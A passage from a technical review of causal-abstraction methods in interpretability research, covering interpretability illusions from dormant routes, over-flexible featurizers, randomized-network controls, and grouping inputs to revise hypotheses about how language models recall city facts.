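For the names, they point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a network that gets about 91.6% right, so it failed by interchange intervention accuracy. They also object to measuring lost preference, because a network can lose about half of its preference without changing its answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components carry the position together, so one of them could matter without changing the answer alone,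 and three with an effect of this size would change it reliably.

The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is an additional author of this version.

### What survives on each side

The recall experiment is weak evidence about DAS as researchers normally use it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why the result is so easy to get with a single pair. To a first approximation, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the change in the activation and the direction that later layers respond to. Unless those two point in opposite directions, swapping along the halfway direction pushes the answer the intended way, even if swapping the full vector does nothing. Neither side tested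 whether a direction trained on hundreds of cities, in an MLP that does not supply the continent, would work on new cities.

Overfitting does not explain the result for names, because the test used unseen names and an unseen template. The same pattern appeared when the researchers swapped 100 directions instead of one. Swapping the learned directions removed 62% of the preference, but this fell to 17% when they separated the null-space and row-space parts so that neither could drive the other. Swapping this subspace changed 13% of answers, which is still too few for anyone relying on interchange intervention accuracy to accept the subspace.

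Whether to call the effect an illusion depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a change at this site can steer the answer, a swap that works through a dormant route supports it as well as any other swap. A claim about the recall mechanism is about the steps the network normally takes, so a swap that works only by activating a dormant route does not support it. Makelov and colleagues are therefore right that a successful swap does not prove the model normally recalls the fact that way, although their experiment on facts doesn't show how often this misleads researchers.

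RAVEL and MIB avoid the worst case because they both swap the residual stream, and RAVEL's main results also include unseen cities. Makelov and colleagues call the residual stream "less prone to illusions". At any one token it is a bottleneck, whereas the real signal can bypass a swap made in an MLP.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single DAS direction at each of 18,221 places in the residual streams of six small models, on tasks that include RAVEL's. At 16,489 of them, the learned direction moved the answer significantly further than a full-vector patch at the same place. At 4,300 places, the direction had an effect where the full-vector patch had no detectable effect, even when combined with a patch to another part of the sentence. The median of these 4,300 effects was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

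They trace most of the excess to the training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Most of it disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the full-vector patch. The route often ran through attention, because a learned direction can make the final token attend more to the altered token than it would after a full swap. Fixing the attention weights at their base-prompt values removed 75% of the summed effect at the 4,300 places.

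This is a reason to be careful with high Cause scores from DAS, but it applies less to MDAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not train their directions to leave other attributes unchanged, and inside the network they tested only one direction at a time, whereas MIB swaps hundreds at once.

### Checks for a dormant route

A researcher testing where a model holds the continent Paris is in should prefer the residual stream to the hidden layer of an MLP. But the residual stream at a token is a bottleneck only for that token, and the final token may already have information about Paris from earlier layers, so the remaining checks are still necessary.

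The check that takes the least work is to compare swapping the learned features with patching the full vector at the same token and layer, using only prompts that ask for the continent, because a full-vector patch is bound to fail on the others. If swapping the features often produces "Asia" and patching the full vector rarely does, the feature swap probably works by a route the model does not normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the two effects side by side, then repeating the feature swap with attention held fixed.

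A larger effect than swapping the full vector does not prove that a swap uses a dormant route, because the residual-stream direction for names also had a larger effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. An equal effect does not rule out a dormant route either, because swapping either direction in the three-number network has exactly the same effect as swapping the full vector.

If the site is inside an MLP, the researcher should also remove the null-space part and repeat the swap. If the swap's effect then mostly disappears, that is a strong warning when the full-vector patch also fails, but weaker evidence on its own, as the three-number network shows. In the residual stream, this check requires knowing which later components read the feature, because the relevant null space depends on those components.

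Checking whether swapped vectors look normal would flag (0, 1) in the two-number example, since no city produces it, but an unusual vector does not always mean that the swap triggered a dormant route. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that several common interventions produce unusual activations, some harmless and some that trigger dormant behaviour, and it offers no general way to tell which are harmful. Its modified training loss reduces both kinds, though only in simple settings so far. The size of the change cannot be used to identify a dormant route either, since a swap along a direction never changes the vector by more than the full swap does.

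The most informative check is to find which components write to the direction and which read from it in ordinary runs. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues projected the output of every attention head and MLP onto the residual-stream direction. Only the heads that the earlier study had identified as sending the position signal gave different values for the two name orders. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the attention of the heads that pick the name, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Swapping the MLP direction wrote a strong position signal into the residual stream, but the MLP wrote almost none in ordinary runs, so that direction failed the check.

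For continents, the researcher would look for components at "Paris" whose output along the learned direction differs between European and Asian cities, then for attention heads at the final token that respond to that output. This takes more work than for the names, where the earlier study had already identified the heads. Geva and colleagues' account suggests that early MLP layers write the information and upper attention heads read it, but it does not identify which layers and heads handle continents.

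## When the map is too flexible to test anything

A swap through a dormant route depends on something the network could do but normally doesn't. With a flexible enough featurizer, a swap can succeed even if the network has no such ability, because the featurizer can compute the right answer itself. DAS avoids most of this risk by allowing only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map.

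Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what follows if researchers use that freedom. If any invertible map may serve as featurizer, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. Prompts are, since each is a finite string of tokens.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding.
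3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer. This can fail for a few rare tokens.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

### How the proof works

Suppose four prompts ask for the continent of Paris, the language of Paris, the continent of Tokyo and the language of Tokyo. The featurizer turns their activations into the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either number alone identifies the prompt. Someone claims that the first number holds the continent. Copying that number from the third prompt's code into the first prompt's code gives (3, 1), which no prompt has. The inverse map can therefore turn (3, 1) into any unused activation, including one from which the network answers "Asia".

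| Base prompt | Source prompt | Code after the swap | Answer needed if the first number holds the continent | Answer needed if it holds the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, continent | Tokyo, continent | (3, 1) | Asia | Europe |
| Paris, language | Tokyo, continent | (3, 2) | French | Japanese |
| Paris, continent | Paris, continent | (1, 1) | the network's own | the network's own |

Both hypotheses pass, each with its own inverse map. The code after a swap identifies the two prompts the researcher combined, and therefore the answer the hypothesis predicts, so the inverse map works as a lookup table. The map stays invertible because a whole region of activations produces each answer, and that region has enough points to give every prompt and swap its own.

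The last row explains the fifth assumption. If the base and source are the same, an invertible map returns the original activation, so it cannot correct an answer the network already gets wrong.

The proof treats all the tokens of a layer as one activation, so the map has access to the question in the prompt. A false claim is less likely to pass when the swap is made at "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of", because the question comes later and a single vector has to produce "Asia", "France" and "French", depending on what follows. If the later layers always derive the continent from the country, no such vector exists and even the most flexible map will fail. MIB also allows swaps at the final token of the prompt, where the map has access to the question and this constraint no longer applies.

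### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible residual network, a multi-layer network whose input can be computed exactly from its output.

The first experiment used a small three-layer network trained on the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs are alike. When the map was a rotation, accuracy for the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" fell sharply in the third layer. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy.

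They then tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training, on the task of ending a sentence about two people with the right name. The high-level model had one variable, for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the flexible map aligned the high-level model with all four. The alignment was perfect for every size before any training, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training.

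The untrained models violate the fifth assumption but can still score 100%, because a real swap never tests the network's unaltered answer. A network that fails a task unaided but succeeds after every swap is probably getting the answers from the map. Tests of recall usually can't show this warning sign, because researchers keep only prompts that the network answers correctly.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before, during and after this point. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. The rotation's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

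Two results limit how far the theorem applies in practice. When the test sentences used names that did not appear in training, the flexible map scored poorly. And in the small network, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their map's limited capacity, since the network seems to preserve the first item.

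### The new scores for city attributes

The problem reached research on factual recall in 2025, when BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition using MIB's tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions of DAS, both from the same team. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

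| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83% (75%) | 64% (58%) | 70% (63%) |
| Orthogonal projection with tanh | 89% (84%) | 79% (70%) | 79% (72%) |
| Non-linear featurizer | 89% (83%) | 78% (70%) | 79% (72%) |

Measured from the 50% that a useless swap scores, the result for country rises from 28% of the possible range to 58%. The non-linear featurizer adds a small two-layer network at the stage of DAS training that mixes the features of the two prompts:

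$$h = \text{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

Here $x$ is the vector being transformed, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices that expand it and then shrink it, GeLU is a smooth non-linear function, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The mixed features can then depend on combinations of directions as well as on individual ones. The orthogonal version omits the two-layer network, keeps only the tanh, and does just as well on cities.

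If these gains reflect the model, Llama 3.1 8B stores countries and languages at least partly separately, and DAS failed to detect this. If the two attributes always changed together, a country or language swap could score only about 75%, or a few points more because some cities share a language, compared with the 79% scores here.

Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes this, because the featurizer may itself have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model. Averaged over all layers, the new methods score at least as high as DAS does at its best layer, which gives some reason to suspect this. Sutter and colleagues saw something similar in their small network, where the flexible map made every layer look equally good.

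But some evidence counts against this explanation. On a test of whether Llama carries a one when adding two numbers, the orthogonal version scored 65% at the best layer, the same as DAS. A map that could fit anything should have improved that score too. Arad and colleagues also write that the two-layer network is active only during training. If the scored swap uses just the rotation that remains, the final map is no more flexible than the one in DAS, and the gain comes from better training. Scoring the rotation by itself would settle this and would take only one more round of swaps.

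### Several explanations can pass the same test

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms for XOR by swapping the values of subsets of neurons, without any learned map. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network.

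They call two explanations incompatible if the explanations use different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The networks they tested are far smaller than a language model, for which nobody can list all the candidate explanations, but a larger network has more places where a false explanation could fit. For city facts, the separate-attributes model and the chain model already make the same predictions for a continent swap.

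*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes of this ambiguity. The test may be too weak to distinguish the candidates, or the network may have several mechanisms that are each sufficient. The paper illustrates the second cause with a network that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. Deleting either copy doesn't change the output, so A alone and B alone both look like complete explanations. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since they are equally simple.

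Swaps do better here. Suppose 1 stands for Asia and 0 for Europe. Copying A from Tokyo into Paris gives "Asia", as expected if A alone holds the continent. Copying A from Paris into Tokyo should then give "Europe", but it gives "Asia" because B still holds Tokyo's value, so the claim is false. A researcher who used only Asian cities as sources would have missed this. It is much harder to know which swaps will expose the second route in a language model, where different sets of layers can recall the same fact.

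### Running the test on a network that knows nothing

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The paper recommends an equivalent check for neural networks. The researcher randomizes the network's weights, repeats the whole analysis, including any training of the map, and does this $B$ times. The p-value is

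$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If 20 random networks all score lower than the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer map, the random networks would match any score the trained one could get, so the p-value would be 1.

The paper applied this check to probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. In Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation from the token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained layers did only slightly better than probes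 on the random ones, although the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Without this check, a researcher could easily have credited the layers with geographical knowledge that was already in the embeddings.

Full randomization is less useful for a swap test of city facts. An untrained network cannot name the language of Paris, so with a rotation it will probably fail most of the prompts whose answers should stay the same and score far below 50%. Almost any result on the trained network would beat that. The paper lists other controls that remove less, and some of them can be adapted to recall:

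| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Random weights in every layer | The map supplies both the facts and the answers |
| Random weights only in the layers before the swap | The map can work from the city's name without the network's recall |
| A copy saved before the network learned the facts | The map is ahead of the network |
| The trained network, with a random continent assigned to each city | The map memorizes a label for each city |

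The last control suits the shared-task featurizers best, because it leaves the network able to answer. The researcher trains the map to make Tokyo's features produce a wrong answer, such as "Africa". If that works nearly as well as training for "Asia", the original score reflects the map's capacity to memorize.

These controls take longer for DAS than for most methods because every repetition trains a new map. At the speed Huang and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B, 20 repetitions with 30,000 training examples each would take a little over eight hours for one token and layer. That is practical for the layer behind a main result, but probably not for every layer.

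### Which maps should count

Decades before Sutter and colleagues proved their theorem, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument that nearly any object implements nearly any computation if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that whether something implements a computation always depends on which maps are permitted. They would permit every map, since even a contrived one gives a researcher control over the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network does in new situations, which requires features that the network itself uses.

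I think this concedes too much for claims about recall. If we allow every map, Llama implements both the separate-attributes model and its rivals, so saying that it implements one of them is uninformative. The point about prediction is more useful because it gives a reason to prefer some maps over others.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. This restriction worked well on Pythia, where the rotation's score rose as the model learned the task, but it is not a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and a rotation can also change the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. The restriction also assumes that the network represents each attribute in its own linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that violates this assumption,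 but most searches have used linear methods, which would be unlikely to find one.

Some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's length, so no rotation can separate the two. If Llama stored country and language in a similar way, they would appear entangled under DAS. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is less of a problem because a researcher can swap the whole plane that contains the circle.

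Another option is to allow flexible maps but require them to work on entities they weren't trained on. The map for the name task failed this test on new names, and a lookup table for cities would fail on new cities too. The test is reliable only if the network represents new cities in the same way as those used to train the map. If the network recalls each city's latitude separately, a correct account of that would fail the test.

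Testing on new entities does not rule out a map that does the computation itself. In the small network, the flexible map scored over 80% on held-out inputs even though the network's weights were random. Even linear probes could read the continent of new cities from Llama 2 7B. A flexible map could read the continent from Tokyo's vector and then write whatever makes the later layers produce "Asia", whether or not the model normally uses that continent information. Such a map could generalize well and still be wrong about how the model recalls the fact.

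Reporting the score on an untrained network would catch such a map if the map succeeds there too, as it did in the small network. But a random network lacks the facts as well as the mechanism, so a map that reads continents from a trained network's vectors may find nothing to read in a random one. The trained network would then score much higher even though its score came from the map rather than the mechanism. Randomizing only the layers after the swap would be a better check, because the vector at "Tokyo" would still contain the continent but the later layers would have lost the mechanism that normally uses it.

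The remaining option is to penalize complex maps. On Pythia-410M, the number of layers the map needed fell as the model learned, so the simplest map that works carries information about the network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how many points of accuracy should justify another layer, and Sutter and colleagues note that the older debate about how complex a probe should be allowed to be was never settled. Penalizing complexity also makes sense only if the network's own encoding is simple in the terms the researcher has chosen. Geiger and colleagues offer some support for this idea, citing evidence that networks that generalize tend to find compressed solutions, but a compressed solution need not be linear.

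Restrictions on the map could also come from outside the network. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using linguistic theory to decide which maps are acceptable. That may work for grammar, but there is no comparable theory of how a person or a machine should encode which continent a city is in.

For city attributes, publishing a curve of accuracy against map depth would be more informative than picking a penalty. A researcher could train a rotation and then maps of one, two, four and eight layers, and score each on unseen cities with their true continents. A separate test would train the same maps on randomly assigned continents and score them on the training cities. If the rotation already achieves most of the accuracy on unseen cities, the choice of map hardly matters. If that accuracy rises only at the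 depth where the map also starts to fit the random continents, the increase is not evidence about Llama.

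## Reading a middling score and revising the hypothesis

Most scores for city facts lie between the floor and 100%, and very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. Suppose a hypothesis scores 70% on swaps that should all change the answer. It may be roughly right for every city, with failures scattered at random, or exactly right for most cities and wrong for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis with this score is mostly successful or could be completely misleading.

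The score is the share of swaps that succeed, and each swap involves two inputs, a base and a source. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the hypothesis holds for 70% of inputs. If the hypothesis holds for 84% of inputs, and a swap succeeds only when the hypothesis holds for both of its inputs, the score is 0.84², or about 70%. The table shows three patterns that would each give this score with 1,000 inputs.

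| Pattern behind the 70% | Pairs that work in both directions | Largest set in which every pair works |
|---|---|---|
| Each swap has a 70% chance of success | 49% | about 15 inputs |
| The hypothesis holds for 840 inputs, and every swap involving the other 160 fails | about 70% | 840 inputs |
| Swaps work within a group of 820 and within a group of 180, but not between them | about 70% | 820 inputs |

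In the first case, the failures have no pattern, and the researcher needs a cleaner alignment. In the second, the researcher can look for what is different about the 160 inputs. In the third, the high-level model probably lacks a variable that distinguishes the two groups.

### Linking inputs whose swaps work both ways

Geiger and colleagues looked for such sets in 2021 in a network that judges whether one sentence implies another. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers, then searched 1,000 examples for the largest set in which every pair was linked. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failed swap counts as total failure.

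*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a more tolerant procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or another method.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, link the pairs that work both ways, and search for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either labelled properties of the input or sparse-autoencoder features of its activation.

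Finding the largest fully linked set is computationally hard, so the search approximates it. It starts a group from each of the ten inputs with the most links, adds one input at a time while more than 98% of the pairs in the group are linked, and keeps the largest group. It then removes that group and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. The classifier in step 4 guards against groups that exist only by chance, since nothing about a new input would predict whether it belongs to one. Step 3 takes the longest. With 512 inputs it requires 261,632 swaps, which would take about an hour and a half at the speed Huang and colleagues reported for city prompts in Llama 2 7B.

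The researchers first tried the procedure on a task with a known structure. They trained GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. Their first high-level model had only one variable, the final answer, and DAS found features at an early position that scored about 78% for it. In one of the resulting groups of inputs, "A and B" was false for most inputs, so their answers depended only on C, while in the other it was mostly true.

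The features therefore seemed to hold C instead of the answer. A rough calculation supports this. If A, B and C are each true half the time, copying C alone gives the answer predicted for a swap of the final answer in 81% of cases, close to the 78% that the original hypothesis got right. The researchers added a variable for "A and B", ran the procedure again on an early signal for that variable, and found that it split further into A and B. They had now recovered the whole formula from a partly correct hypothesis. They could also rule out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answers by different steps.

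### The language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B

The same researchers then tested facts learned in training. They used MDAS to find a subspace for the city's language in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the city's name. MDAS also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged. On held-out pairs, only 14.3% of swaps gave the predicted answer, and about 10% of pairs were linked.

The search found two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps within each group succeeded about 98% of the time, but swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features reproduced the grouping with 90% accuracy.

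The search accepts only groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, so the 98% is not itself a finding. The size of the groups is more informative. Because only 10% of all pairs are linked, the two groups together can contain at most about 45% of the cities.

The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. Even that conclusion may be too strong. A swap between two cities that share a language is not supposed to change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would link every such pair and no others. The most common languages would form the largest groups, and the search would find those first. This fits the finding that English separated first and Spanish second when the researchers allowed fewer groups.

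The totals also fit this explanation. By the earlier estimate from MIB's pairs, 10 to 14% of random city pairs share a language, which is close to both the 14.3% success rate and the 10% of pairs where the swap works in both directions. If each swap had an independent 14.3% chance of success, only about 2% of pairs would work in both directions. Success evidently depends on which two cities are involved, as it would if a shared language caused it.

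The two studies sampled cities differently, so the match could be partly a coincidence. The researcher could easily check this by linking all cities with the same answer, without any swap, and comparing the groups. The researcher could also count only pairs with different languages, where a success means the answer changed. The classifier does not settle the question, because it only probes the activation.

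### How 14.3% fits with MIB's 70%

For the same attribute in the same network, MIB reports an accuracy of 70% with DAS. Most of the difference comes from the pairs.

| | *Bucketing the Good Apples* | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | Asks for the language | Asks for the language in half of the pairs, and for the country or continent in the rest |
| Source prompt | Same wording, different city | A question about another attribute, or a sentence from Wikipedia |
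| Score of a swap that does nothing | about 10 to 14% | about 55 to 57% |
| Site | Last token of the city, layer 14 | Better of two tokens, best layer |
| Training | MDAS | DAS |
| What counts as success | One direction for the 14.3%, both directions for a link | One direction |

Both studies drop prompts that the network answers wrongly, so ordinary errors do not explain the gap. This filtering matters a good deal in MIB, where Llama 3.1 8B answers only 66.5% of the city prompts correctly.

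The two scores are easier to compare after a conversion. Suppose a subspace changes the language as predicted in 14.3% of cases and never disturbs another attribute. On MIB's pairs it would score

$$\frac{14.3\% + 100\%}{2} \approx 57\%$$

The choice of pairs can therefore account for 43 of the 56 points between the two results. The remaining 13 points reflect a real difference between the subspaces. To reach 70%, MIB's subspace must have produced the source city's language in at least 40% of the pairs where that was the expected answer. The weaker result may partly come from a less thorough search, since the 2026 researchers tried widely spaced layers first and then looked more closely only at the promising ones.

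### A revision that worked

The clearest example of a successful revision concerns facts the network has to find in the prompt instead of recalling from training. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", it must find the group that contains "pie" and return the person. The usual high-level model had one variable, the group's position in the list. On this account, the network works out that "pie" is in the second group and then fetches the person from that group.

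This model explained swaps well for lists of two or three groups. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested it on lists of up to 20 groups. They copied the whole vector at the final token, in the last layer before the network retrieves the answer. At the beginning and end of the list, the network output the item at the position copied from the source prompt. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups.

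The revised hypothesis adds two mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the network carries forward the word in the question, such as "Ann", and uses it to find the group that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, the network carries forward a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if the answer occurs in the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism is useful to a transformer because a token's vector cannot contain information about later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so the network cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a "Tim" vector that contains "tea". It can instead store a pointer to Tim at "tea" and retrieve it from there.

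The researchers built pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In the base prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

| What the swap carries over | Predicted answer |
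|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | tea |
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The swap in the last row might instead have copied the finished answer "pie". To test this, the researchers changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not occur in the base prompt. The network did not answer "cod" after the usual swap, but it did after a swap one layer later. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base prompt.

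In the middle of the list, a model relies most on the lexical mechanism if the question's answer comes last in its group, and on the reflexive mechanism if it comes first. This pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, and two of them on all ten.

Their revised high-level model gives each group *i* in the list a score:

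$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve centered on the copied position, and its width $\sigma$ is larger in the middle of the list. Each other term raises the score of a single group.

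To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions and averaged the network's probabilities. They then measured how well each version of the model predicted the averages for held-out combinations. On their scale, 1 means identical probabilities and 0 means no overlap. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, averaged over the answer's place within its group.

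| High-level model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| Lexical and reflexive, no position | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Exact position, lexical and reflexive | 0.85 |
| Blurred position, lexical and reflexive | 0.95 |

Allowing the position to be imprecise raised agreement from 0.44 to 0.76, and adding the two new mechanisms raised it to 0.95. On a second task, and on both tasks in Qwen 2.5 7B, agreement with the full model was 0.92 to 0.95.

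An agreement of 0.95 measures how well the model predicts averages over many swaps, so it is not comparable with an interchange intervention accuracy of 95%, and individual answers can still be hard to predict. The swaps also replaced the whole vector, so they do not show that the three signals occupy separate features. The balance between the mechanisms changes in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the position became even less precise.

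*Bucketing the Good Apples* tests whether automatic grouping can find the weakness of the position-only model. In Gemma-2-2B, with lists of ten groups, 24% of pairs were linked. The well-explained inputs mostly asked about the first three groups or the last one, and the poorly explained inputs mostly asked about the six in between.

The researchers then used this to sort new prompts. Swaps succeeded 90% of the time among prompts that a simple position-based rule assigned to the well-explained group, and 98% of the time when a classifier using sparse-autoencoder features assigned them instead.

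This is stronger evidence than the English-speaking group provides. If the four well-explained positions are equally common, about three quarters of the pairs combine two different positions, and in those pairs a correct swap has to change the answer. But the researchers already knew about the failure in the middle. The grouping shows where the position-only model fails, and they needed separate experiments to find the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

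### Combining simple models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the idea of mixing high-level models from Pîslar and colleagues, who had assigned different inputs to different models. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested whether each layer held the numbers separately, the sum of two of them or the complete sum. The network held the numbers separately up to layer 4 and held only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, each of the more specific hypotheses was partly right.

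The complete-sum model scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial. It claims only that some part of the activations determines the answer, without naming any intermediate step. A combined model therefore assigns as many inputs as it can to informative models and leaves the rest to the trivial one. The strength of the combined hypothesis is its coverage:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

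The researcher has to weigh strength against accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but explains nothing, and assigning every input to one informative model makes a strong claim that may often be wrong. The researcher therefore sets a minimum accuracy, and a greedy search assigns as many inputs as it can to informative models without falling below that minimum.

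In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions from a set of only 64. When the required accuracy was 100%, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a minimum of 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them brought no benefit. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without its accuracy threshold.

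Some of the improvement may come from selection, because the search chooses inputs based on the results of their own swaps. A combination of models becomes a real explanation when a rule fixed in advance predicts which model applies to a new input. For lists, position provides such a rule.

One could propose that the network derives a city's language from its country when one language dominates there, as in France, but stores the language separately for cities in multilingual countries such as Switzerland. Copying the country from Tokyo should then change the language of Paris to Japanese but leave the language of Geneva as French. A researcher could test this on cities that were not used to form the hypothesis.

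### Deciding what to do next

A score near the floor is usually a reason to change the alignment before changing the hypothesis. If the separate Cause and Isolation scores show that the swap does almost nothing, the researcher should try other layers, tokens or subspace sizes. If they show that the swap moves the whole city, a smaller subspace may help, but the researcher should also score the recorded answers against the chain and city-identity models. Giving up the hypothesis makes sense if a rival model predicts the answers better and several methods fail at sites where a full-vector patch changes the answer.

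A researcher with a middling score should first set aside pairs whose answer would not change anyway and look at each attribute separately. The next step is to link the inputs and search for groups, both with the learned features and with random ones. If the learned features produce no larger groups than the random ones, the failures have no useful pattern and the alignment needs improvement. If they do, the researcher should find a rule that describes the group, check it on new inputs, and add the variable or mechanism it suggests. The researcher should then compare the old and revised models on prompts that neither has been fitted to.

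A near-perfect score is a reason to try harder prompts, because the first set may not separate the hypothesis from its rivals. The position-only model looked right until the lists grew longer. Mueller and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for the carried one in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Features at the final token seemed to hold it when the pairs of sums were chosen to differ in the carry, but the test failed completely when the sums were chosen at random. The tens digit of the answer had changed whenever the carry did in the original pairs, so the features probably held that digit instead.
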